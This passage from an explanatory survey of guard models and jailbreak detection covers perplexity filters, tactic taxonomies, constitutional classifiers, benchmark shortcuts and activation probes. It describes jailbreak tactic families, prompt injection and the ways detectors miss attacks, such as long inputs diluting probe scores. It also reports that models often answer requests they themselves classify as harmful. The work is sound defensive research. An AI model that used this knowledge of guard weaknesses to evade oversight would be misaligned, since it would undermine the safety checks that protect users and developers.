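Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Some attackers use software to search for strings of characters that make a model comply, and the results often look like gibberish, which has a very high perplexity. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, cite earlier evidence that malicious prompts often have abnormal perplexity. But a jailbreak written as a fluent story should have normal perplexity. Harmless computer code, error logs, heavy misspelling and rare languages can all have high perplexity,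 so a filter that blocked every request above a fixed threshold would probably block many programmers. Measuring perplexity takes one pass over each request by a language model, which can be small.

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model produces for a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so an attack from the training data and a paraphrase of it can have similar embeddings even if they share no words. Word counts miss such paraphrases. The drawback is that the student's question and a burglar's can also have similar embeddings, because they mean almost the same thing unless the burglar asks for instructions.

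Majhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a 768-number embedding from Mamba-130M. In a test on familiar attacks, it caught about as many as LightGBM but flagged 130 harmless prompts, compared with 68 for LightGBM. This shows that richer features don't automatically reduce false alarms, but it isn't a fair test of embeddings, which have the least to add on familiar attacks.

### Named tactics

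Another approach is to look for the tactic behind the wording. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English language model, in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation with tactics from seven families:

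- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- claims of special privileges
- persuasion
- overloading the model with distracting tasks
- encoding and disguise
- conflicting goals
- "data poisoning", which here means planting false or harmful material earlier in the conversation

They argue that this helps with attacks spread over several messages, where the attacker starts steering the conversation early but may not mention the harmful topic until the end.

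To test the idea, GPT-5 was given the user's side of 91 conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of the attempts with an ordinary prompt and 78.0% when the prompt included the list of tactics. With the list, it caught 13 that it had missed with the ordinary prompt and missed 2 that it had caught, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It missed another 18 with both prompts.

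All 91 conversations were successful attacks, so the experiment could not measure a false positive rate. A prompt that lists dozens of ways to attack a model may simply make GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, including harmless ones. There is some evidence for this, because GPT-5 remained poor at identifying the tactics. In a separate test that included both sides of the conversation, it identified 22% of the correct tactic families without the list and 26% with it. If the list had helped by teaching GPT-5 to recognise tactics, this improvement would probably have been larger.

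Giarrusso and colleagues consider unnecessary blocking less serious than missed attacks. That is true of a single exchange, but harmless users vastly outnumber attackers, and many of these tactics are also ordinary ways of talking, such as writing fiction, repeating yourself or saying that something is urgent. One tactic on the list is to present a request as academic research, so the student would match it by truthfully mentioning her essay. The list also can't help detect attackers who just ask. Students used no tactic in 110 of the conversations, and 7 of those attacks succeeded.

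### Ratings of tone and intent

Nguyen and colleagues used one set of models to rate each prompt and another to decide whether the ratings indicated a jailbreak. Their data consisted of 158 conversations, with 2,302 prompts, from 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise by talking to simulated patients. Six people rated every prompt for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction (how far the prompt pulls the conversation off course). Two people separately labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or not.

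The researchers trained seven small BERT-type language models to predict the ratings and kept the best one for each feature. DistilBERT was best for professionalism, BERT for medical relevance, and BioBERT, which was also trained on biomedical papers, for the other two features. The predictions accounted for 50% to 61% of the variation in the human ratings. Seven simple classifiers then used the four predicted ratings to classify each prompt as a jailbreak or not.

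The test set had 281 prompts from 11 conversations that were not used in training. The best classifier, a random forest, caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 harmless prompts. With human ratings in place of the predicted ones, it caught 55 jailbreaks and flagged 14 harmless prompts. Better rating models could therefore reduce both kinds of error, but the four features still missed six jailbreaks with human ratings.

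Many of the missed jailbreaks were polite requests in which students asked the simulated patient directly for the answers. Such requests defeat the exercise but are professional and medically relevant. "Listen to his forehead" was missed because it sounds clinical, although it makes no medical sense. False alarms included unfinished sentences, casual remarks such as "Good for you", and messages that mixed a joke with a proper medical question. Some labels were doubtful. For example, annotators had marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak, though a doctor might well ask it.

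The four ratings are easy to inspect, which helps a reviewer see why the system flagged a message. But Nguyen and colleagues define a jailbreak partly as a decline in professionalism, relevance and ethical behaviour, so the ratings predict the label partly by definition. Tone is a much weaker clue for a general assistant, because someone who wants help with fraud has good reason to be polite.

A larger model can judge intent directly, without separate ratings. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guards from 17 developers, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 that were simply instructed to act as guards. On plain harmful content, the best general-purpose models and the best specialised guards both caught 93% to 96% of it, and the specialised guards were typically about five times faster. On jailbreaks, general-purpose models had the higher median detection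 rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. But the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times more than specialised guards, which is hard to justify for screening every request but reasonable for a small share of traffic or for offline analysis.

### From test sets to live traffic

In the familiar test, 97.8% of LightGBM's flags were correct. If 100 in every million exchanges were misuse and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 96 of those 100 and about 24,700 harmless exchanges, so only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would block one harmless request in 40.

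The same effect appears on a small scale in the clinical study. During cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained on part of the data and tested on the rest, the random forest had a precision of 91%. Its reported error rates imply that about half of those prompts were jailbreaks. In the held-out conversations, where 22% of prompts were jailbreaks, precision fell to 75%. If half of the held-out prompts had been jailbreaks, precision would have been 91% again, so the lower share of jailbreaks explains essentially the whole fall. With the same error rates, precision would be about 10% if 1% of prompts were jailbreaks.

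Correcting for the base rate is simple arithmetic if the false positive rate is right, but that rate depends on which harmless prompts a test contains. Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded borderline requests from their content tests, and most of their harmless examples come from an existing set of clearly harmless prompts. This makes the labels reliable, but it removes hard negatives such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. A guard could do very well on that test and still block the student. Live traffic also contains many easy requests, so the average false positive rate might not change much, but the errors would disproportionately affect people who work in security, medicine or law.

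The most worrying problem is that a classifier can score well without learning anything about harmful intent. If a training set contains thousands of copies of a few of the reusable templates that Piet and colleagues describe, the classifier can memorise their wording instead. Majhi and colleagues report that a simple classifier using only ten words or word pairs reaches an F1 of 0.784 on familiar attacks but 0.009 on unfamiliar ones.

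A prompt's source can also reveal its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. In such a mixture, a classifier can label a prompt harmless because it is formatted like a company email, whatever it requests. Fomin measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. He used activation probes, not word counts, so the shortcut also affects more sophisticated features. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

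This may partly explain why LightGBM failed on the "unfamiliar attacks" of Majhi and colleagues. One of their five held-out collections is AdvBench, which Fomin describes as direct harmful requests, and LightGBM may have learned to detect jailbreak templates, which such requests lack. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found the same weakness in commercial guards, some of which recognised known jailbreak patterns but caught almost none of the harmful questions that testers asked directly. The results of Waibl and colleagues suggest that the best specialised guards no longer have this weakness.

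A guard can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing attacks. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B, which looks for harmful content, scored zero in all the jailbreak tests of Majhi and colleagues. They attribute this to their prompts, most of which try to manipulate the model without being harmful on the surface. That explanation is plausible for the familiar collections, but not for AdvBench, where the requests are openly harmful and a content guard should catch at least some. The zero there may reflect a fault in how they ran the guard.

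A test needs harmless requests inside jailbreak templates to separate the effect of the template from that of the request's intent. Waibl and colleagues built such a test by applying the same set of jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, which produced 6,406 prompts. A guard that responds only to the template will flag the harmless prompts as often as the harmful ones.

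## Experiments on training data and labels for guard models

Specialised jailbreak detectors did badly on this kind of test. All five that Waibl and colleagues tried flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts in jailbreak form. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, was the most extreme, flagging 95.3% of the attacks and 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The median share of harmless prompts flagged was about 50% for specialised detectors and 14% for general-purpose models.

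A guard trained to flag every jailbreak template would fail this test by behaving as it was trained to. A guard's behavior therefore depends a lot on the choice of training examples and labels.

### Building a guard from a written policy

Developers usually make a guard by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and training it further on labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's constitutional classifiers this way, one for requests and another for answers, to stop an assistant from helping with chemical weapons.

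They began with the constitution. Its harmful half covers acquiring, producing and weaponising a defined list of chemicals, and getting round the controls on them. Its harmless half lists ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, medicines and school experiments, along with requests on other subjects, including harmful ones such as hacking. This guard should therefore pass both the student's question about Equifax and a request for ransomware. Refusing or blocking the ransomware request is left to the assistant's own training or to other guards.

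Next, a "helpful-only" model, which has not learned to refuse, wrote requests for every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. Each text's label comes from the instruction that produced it, so a refusal left in place of a harmful answer would be labelled harmful.

The researchers then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the assistant's standing instructions, wrapping them in known jailbreaks and combining these methods. Because the meaning stays the same, each new version keeps the original label, so one labelled request can produce many training examples. More kinds of variation generally made the classifiers better at catching attacks, as did more data or a larger model. The researchers also added harmless requests and answers, collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

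For an earlier version of the guard, Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new attacks along with harmless counterparts, known as hard negatives, and this improved the classifiers. They left this material out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels unreliable.

Classifiers performed best when they started from a model with no training in refusal or helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be harmless has already learned its own notion of harm, and may flag any discussion of explosives even though this constitution forbids such discussion only when it relates to chemical weapons.

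Finally, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The guards could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. On single WildChat requests, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.

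The classifiers caught far fewer attacks when the researchers removed the examples made from the harmless half of the constitution but kept the contractors' text. Including those examples improved robustness by over 40%. The limits on false positives help explain why. A guard that gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions needs a high threshold to stay within its limit, and more attacks then score below that threshold. Training the guard to recognize harmless text lets the developer lower the threshold.

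### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The input classifier reads the whole request inside instructions that end with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The model has to complete the sentence, so the task resembles the next-word prediction it was first trained on.

For the output classifier, which has to score the answer at every token, Sharma and colleagues added a small layer that turns the model's internal numbers into a score. Each training answer has a single label *y*, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

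loss = *λ* × (next-word loss) + Σ<sub>t</sub> BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>t</sub>),

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the score at token *t*, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log *p*<sub>t</sub> for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>) for a harmless one. The first term keeps the model in practice at predicting text, and *λ* sets how much that counts.

When a harmful answer begins "Certainly, here is an overview," the loss penalises a low score at that point, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Training on harmless answers that begin the same way pushes the score down. The classifier should therefore learn to give such openings a middling score and raise it as the content becomes clearly harmful.

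There is a mismatch between this loss and how the system uses the scores. If the scores at three tokens are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the system stops at the second token. The low third score can't undo that, but the loss rewards it as if it could. One remedy is to replace each score with the highest so far. Training then learns only from the highest-scoring token, however, which can make it unstable. The researchers therefore blended the two:

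*p*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *ω*) × *s*<sub>t</sub> + *ω* × max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t</sub>),

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the raw score. The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Next-word prediction was more accurate for both classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues used the token-by-token layer for answers because it made streaming simpler. This layer can also stop an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of the blocked attempts the user would already have seen harmful text. About 4.5% of the attempts therefore either got past the guards or were stopped too late.

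### Results on a fixed set of attacks

The rise in refused jailbreaks from 14% to over 95%, reported earlier, was measured on a fixed test set. Sharma and colleagues combined jailbreak techniques and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from the helpful-only model, so the test contains only attacks that can work. The main result comes from 5,681 attempts whose techniques did not appear in the training variations.

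The test used techniques that were new to the classifiers, but all ten questions fall under the constitution. The result is good evidence that the guard recognises forbidden chemistry in unfamiliar wording, but it doesn't show how the guard would handle a kind of harm that the constitution doesn't mention. The researchers also chose their thresholds to do well on their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the 5,681 attempts, the result overstates the guard's performance, but only slightly, because tuning two thresholds leaves little room to overfit to thousands of prompts.

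The researchers compared their fine-tuned classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as the guard, either with instructions alone, with room to reason first or with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they stopped more attacks than any of the prompted versions, refused less ordinary traffic and used less compute. They added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant.

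On 5,000 conversations from Claude's real traffic, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. If 100 in every million exchanges were misuse, as in the earlier example, the guards' precision would be about 2.4%, which is above the 1% at which blocking becomes worthwhile when the harm can't be undone. Chemical-weapons requests are probably much rarer than that, but missing one could also do far more harm than the example assumed.

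Most of the false alarms would affect chemists. On harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the guards blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the assistant itself refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the mistakes come mostly from the classifier's lack of expertise, which better models could reduce.

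### Smaller and faster guards

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, established the usual method for building guards that other companies can run themselves. Meta fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to read each exchange along with a list of six harm categories and write "safe" or "unsafe". Most later guards work similarly. Such models generate their output one token at a time, so even a short verdict adds some delay.

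Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, avoid this with an encoder, a kind of language model that scores a text without writing anything. The smallest of their four models uses an encoder with 32 million parameters. They divided harm into 16 broad categories and hundreds of narrower ones, 996 labels in all, and had language models write 30 harmful prompts for each. One branch of the list covers harmless discussion of sensitive subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity, and supplies the hard negatives. Stepanov and Smechov instead use "hard negatives" to mean harmful prompts that they rewrote until existing guards missed them. A panel of three language models checked whether the rewritten prompts were still harmful.

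They compared their models with seven other guards on 12 tests. Their training data included parts of two public collections, Aegis 2 and WildGuardMix, and four of the tests come from the same families. The table averages the published scores separately for those four tests and the other eight. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless examples.

| Guard | Four related tests | Eight other tests | Median delay per request |
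|---|---|---|---|
| Opir, large | 0.898 | 0.758 | 26 ms |
| Opir, small multilingual | 0.913 | 0.635 | 16 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 0.841 | 0.789 | 98 ms |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.868 | 0.751 | 309 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.824 | 0.707 | 91 ms |

Every guard did worse on the eight other tests, so those are probably harder. But the two Opir models fell the most, and the small one went from first place to last. We would expect this if their success came partly from familiarity with the style and labels of the training collections. Some competitors had a similar advantage, since NVIDIA produced Aegis 2 and PolyGuard's training data builds on WildGuardMix. The Opir paper says in its conclusion that Opir has the highest average score of all the guards, but in its own results Nemotron averages 0.806 and Opir 0.805. On the eight other tests, Nemotron leads by about 0.03.

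Stepanov and Smechov describe all their models as at least ten times faster than Nemotron, but their measurements show this only for the smallest. The large model was about four times as fast, and it processed fewer requests per second than Nemotron, 51 compared with 62. Its short delay helps in a live chat, but it would be no quicker at working through a large store of old conversations.

Opir can also accept new category names at run time, without retraining, but how well it applies them varies widely. The large model assigned categories with an average accuracy of 54% over 17 sets of prompts, with 94% on one set and 26% on another.

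### Guards that explain their verdicts

A guard can write out its reasons before giving a verdict. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, trains an eight-billion-parameter model to do this, though users can turn the reasoning off. The model gives separate verdicts on harm and on attempts to manipulate the assistant, so it can classify a harmless request in a jailbreak template as both safe and manipulative.

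The guard's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it reached its verdict, because it learned from explanations written to fit existing labels. The developers first labelled each training example, then gave a language model instructions chosen to match those labels and asked it to explain the classification. For harmful examples, the instructions included the violated categories. The developers kept an explanation only if its verdict agreed with the label, so a wrong label in the training data would come with a convincing explanation. The guard learns from these explanations to write plausible reasons for a verdict, which can still help a reviewer find the relevant passage.

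Reasoning is also slow. When Sharma and colleagues had a general-purpose model reason about both the request and the answer, it wrote about 480 tokens per exchange, nearly 80% of the roughly 610 tokens in the assistant's average answer. That delay is hard to accept in a live chat but matters much less for exchanges that another guard has already flagged.

### Guards that read the policy when they run

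Changing the constitution means generating new examples and retraining the classifiers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this by taking the developer's policy as input along with the text to be judged, then reasoning about whether the text breaks the policy. A company can then change its rules by editing the policy. This suits products with unusual needs, because the same category of risk can have different implications in different fields (*GuardSet-X*, 2025).

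A guard model can take a policy as input without following it. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard can receive a policy as background but still classifies by its own fixed categories.

*LPG* (2026) tests whether guards follow their instructions. The researchers took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the rules each text broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, did so in only 36%.

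A model that rarely flags anything would also appear to follow the changed policy in this test. This may explain the result for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, which had an F1 of only 27% under the full policy. It can't explain the result for the reasoning version, which had almost the same F1 as DynaGuard (55% against 57%) but followed the changed policy more than twice as often. During its specialised training, DynaGuard seems to have learned a general concept of a violation that it applies even when the policy no longer contains the rule. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar when they started from a model that already had a built-in concept of harm, but three models are too few to show that specialised training usually has this effect.

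A company with a stable policy and heavy traffic therefore has good reason to fine-tune a fast guard. A company whose rules change every week may prefer a guard that reads the policy, despite the delay, but it should first run this deletion test on its own rules.

### Who decides the labels

Human labellers can disagree about what is harmful, especially with dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* describes a fairly careful labelling process in which GPT-4 sorted the prompts into harmless, borderline and harmful, and two AI safety experts then reviewed them independently. Both experts had to agree on the borderline and harmful prompts, and they discussed any differences.

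Even so, the category for expert-advice requests looks doubtful, because every guard flagged less than half of the prompts that the experts had labelled harmful. GPT-4 flagged 30% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20% and DeepSeek V3 only 3%, though all three caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged the most expert-advice prompts, at 47%, although it trailed GPT-4 in almost every other category. The general-purpose models may be failing to recognise harmful requests, or they may be applying a different standard from the two experts for when a chatbot should give such advice, but an average over all categories counts the unflagged prompts as misses either way.

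Some developers keep the disagreement in the labels. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, and a company can treat controversial texts as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). In tests by Waibl and colleagues, strict mode detected 94.9% of harmful requests, more than any other system, with no false alarms. But the tests excluded borderline requests, which would cause most of strict mode's false alarms. They also included only 300 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be close to 1% even on clearly harmless text.

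Synthetic examples raise a different problem, because a model can learn a shortcut from the proportions in the data. AprielGuard's training set has about 328,000 examples. Of those that try to manipulate the assistant, 77% are also harmful, compared with 25% of the rest. A model trained on this set could learn to treat manipulation as a sign of harm. The set includes about 21,000 harmless examples with manipulative wording, which should weaken the shortcut, but nobody can tell from the training data alone whether they are enough.

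Synthetic text can also carry traces of the model that wrote it. In Waibl and colleagues' first trial, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful content and beat every other system by a wide margin. This made them suspicious because another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. When a model from outside the comparison paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts were synthetic, so its score on those prompts had fallen by roughly 9 percentage points. A guard trained and tested on text from the same generator could benefit in the same way, and its developers would have no competitor's score to help them notice.

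### Specialised guards against general-purpose models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* takes its title from the idea that large general-purpose systems tend to beat ones that experts have specialised. It compared general-purpose models, which simply had to say whether a prompt was harmful, with five products sold or distributed as guards. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain harmful questions and jailbreaks and flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. One of the products, LLM Guard, caught 80% of jailbreaks and 0.2% of plain harmful questions. (The main results table gives these two figures the other way round, but the breakdown by type of harm shows that its headings are swapped.)

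The two groups were less distinct than the title suggests. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best of the five products, was itself GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt. GPT-4 had also helped to label the data it ranked first on, although the researchers kept a separate set of prompts for testing it.

A later and larger comparison by Waibl and colleagues, who included that paper's first author, Hadrien Mariaccia, revised the paper's conclusion. Specialised guards had caught up with general-purpose models on plain harmful content, as the previous section reported, and were ahead on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the assistant in material such as a web page. PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught 92.1% of these attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, and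 a hidden instruction can be harmless in itself, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

Newer and larger general-purpose models improved mostly by flagging fewer harmless prompts. On jailbreak tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but caught only about one percentage point more attacks. GPT-5.4 also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, but it caught 86.4% of attacks, compared with 90.5% for the older model. A company that upgrades its guard to the latest model may therefore get fewer complaints without being better protected against attacks.

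Rankings also depend on how a benchmark combines its tests. Artificial Analysis used three datasets, including 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words. It gave each dataset equal weight in the average, so one XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as one from ToxicChat. Equal weighting stops the largest dataset from dominating, but it makes the ranking sensitive to a few hundred handwritten questions. The guards that read a policy received the same broad one for all three datasets, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they handle an unfamiliar policy.

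Several of these comparisons involve companies with a product to sell. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on its comparison, which included NVIDIA's guards, although it describes the analysis as independent and published every prompt it used. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's guards took the top four places, with scores of 85% and 86%, on GuardBench, which combines 40 datasets. According to Waibl and colleagues, another index comes from a guard vendor whose products lead most of the index's categories. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, but a company choosing a guard should at least test it on prompts from its own users.

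The earlier comparison by Mariaccia and colleagues also gives a reason to use a guard even if it is no more capable than the assistant. They found that models often answer questions that they themselves classify as harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large did it for more than half. These models could evidently recognise the harm in many requests that their training failed to make them refuse.

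## Experiments on classifiers that read the model's internal activations

If an assistant can recognise harm in a request and still answer it, its internal computations should contain some trace of that recognition, which a guard could look for. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally discards them, as Anthropic explains in its summary for general readers. An activation probe takes these activations as its input.

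The simplest version, a linear probe, scores token *t* as

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*z*<sub>t</sub>), where *z*<sub>t</sub> = *w* · *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*.

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The product *w* · *h*<sub>t</sub> is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training on labelled examples sets the weights and the constant. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), turns the raw score *z* into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 4 becomes 0.98 and −4 becomes 0.02.

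Running a probe takes very little computation, because the assistant has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate guard, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

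A probe can also score an answer while the assistant is writing it. A separate guard has to process each token after the assistant has produced it, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), an earlier study from Anthropic. But only someone with access to the activations can use a probe. A company that pays for access to an assistant over the internet usually can't see them, so it has to use a separate guard. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so developers have to train a new probe when they replace the assistant.

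### A verdict at every token

Probes have the same difficulty scoring unfinished answers as Sharma and colleagues' output classifier, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose a harmless answer and one that turns into instructions for making a weapon begin with the same introduction. Ordinary training pushes the probe's score for that introduction towards 0.5, although the introduction contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that the probe could give the introduction a low score without being penalised.

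Their first change was to average the raw scores of the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*<sub>t</sub> = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16.

If one token scores 20 and the 15 before it each score −4, the average is −2.5 and the answer continues. Without averaging, that single token would have stopped it. A harmful passage should produce high scores for many tokens in a row, and averaging hardly affects those.

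The second change was to give some positions in the answer more weight than others in the training loss:

loss = Σ<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub> × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>)), where *a*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>s</sub>).

As before, *y* is the label of the whole exchange and BCE is the penalty for a score that disagrees with it. The weights *a*<sub>t</sub> add up to 1, and positions with high scores get nearly all of it. This way of turning scores into weights is known as a softmax. (The full formula divides each score by a "temperature", which the researchers set to 1.)

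Take an answer with 100 scored positions, of which the first 90 score −4 and the last ten score 4. The last ten get 99.7% of the weight. The loss then depends on the label as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 0.42 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, these scores are right, because the probe passed the introduction and caught the instructions. Equal weights still produce a large loss because the probe passed the introduction, while softmax weights produce a very small one. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores would have blocked a good answer. Equal weights then produce a small loss, since 90 of the 100 scores were correct, but softmax weights produce a large one, which better reflects that the user lost the answer.

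The weights add up to 1 even when every score is low, so a harmful exchange that the probe misses completely still produces a large loss. Training then raises the scores of the passage that already had the highest scores.

In use, the system replaces the 16-token average used in training with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running average, so the system has to store only one number. The researchers didn't try training the probe with the moving average.

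### Results on stored attacks

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. They set the threshold of each guard in the comparison so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They counted an attack as successful if the complete answer was harmful and the guard never flagged it. This may understate the success rate, because a flag counted even if it came after the harmful text.

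About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a separate guard about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as well as a guard fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The probe let through the most attacks with neither change to the training, fewer with one, and the fewest with both. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results, as did probes on fewer layers. The softmax loss worked better than the method of Sharma and colleagues, which gradually replaces each score with the highest so far.

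However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate guards did. All of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but ordinary chats contain few advanced science questions, so the probe could still refuse chemists and biologists more often. Its low attack success rate may partly result from flagging more of their harmless requests.

The experiment also used stored attacks, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. If the red-teamers developed them against separate guards, many would exploit the weaknesses of such guards, which would make the probe look better than it is.

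The earlier probes of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues were much weaker. Their study used requests about biological weapons and an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The best probes performed about as well as a separate guard 2% of the assistant's size, and a probe that averaged over the whole request did worse than a guard 0.6% of the assistant's size. Retraining the assistant's final layer as a classifier worked better, matching a guard about a quarter of the assistant's size. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the ablations suggest that the new training methods account for some of the improvement.

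#### Combining a probe with a separate guard

A probe and a separate guard are more useful together if they miss different attacks. If each misses 2% of attacks, only 0.04% get past both when their errors are independent, but 2% do when they miss the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of guards by taking a weighted average of their raw scores. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard together let through fewer attacks than any other pair, including the pair of separate guards, which costs more to run. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate guards did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. This supports the researchers' explanation that the activations contain information that the separate guards don't pick up from the text.

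They chose the weights that gave the best result on the test set, which would normally inflate that result. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights did almost as well.

### How a long input hides an attack

The Anthropic test cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts about a million, enough for several software projects, and the harmful part of a request that long may be a single sentence. Kramár and colleagues studied whether probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash could still detect that part. They scored only the requests, not the model's answers, to identify users seeking help with cyberattacks.

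A linear probe often scores a whole request by averaging the scores of its tokens. Suppose ten tokens contain the harmful instruction and score 5 each, while every other token scores −1. In a request of 20 tokens, the average is 2, and a threshold of 0 catches the attack. In a request of 10,000 tokens, the average is (10 × 5 − 9,990) / 10,000, or about −0.99, which is almost the same as for a harmless request.

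An attention probe is more selective. It learns to give each token a second score, the attention score, which determines how much that token counts in the average. If the ten harmful tokens have an attention score 5 points above the rest, each counts e<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148 times as much as an ordinary token. In a request of 1,000 tokens, they have 60% of the total weight. But in a request of 900,000 tokens, they have less than 0.2%, so they again have little effect on the average.

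The opposite approach is to use only the highest score. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax. It has several "heads", each with its own scoring weights, and adds up each head's highest score. Extra text can't lower a maximum, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million had a very high score by accident, a request of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one. In the tests, one MultiMax probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless requests.

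The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the request, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest of these averages:

score = max<sub>t</sub> (Σ *α*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> / Σ *α*<sub>j</sub>), with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*.

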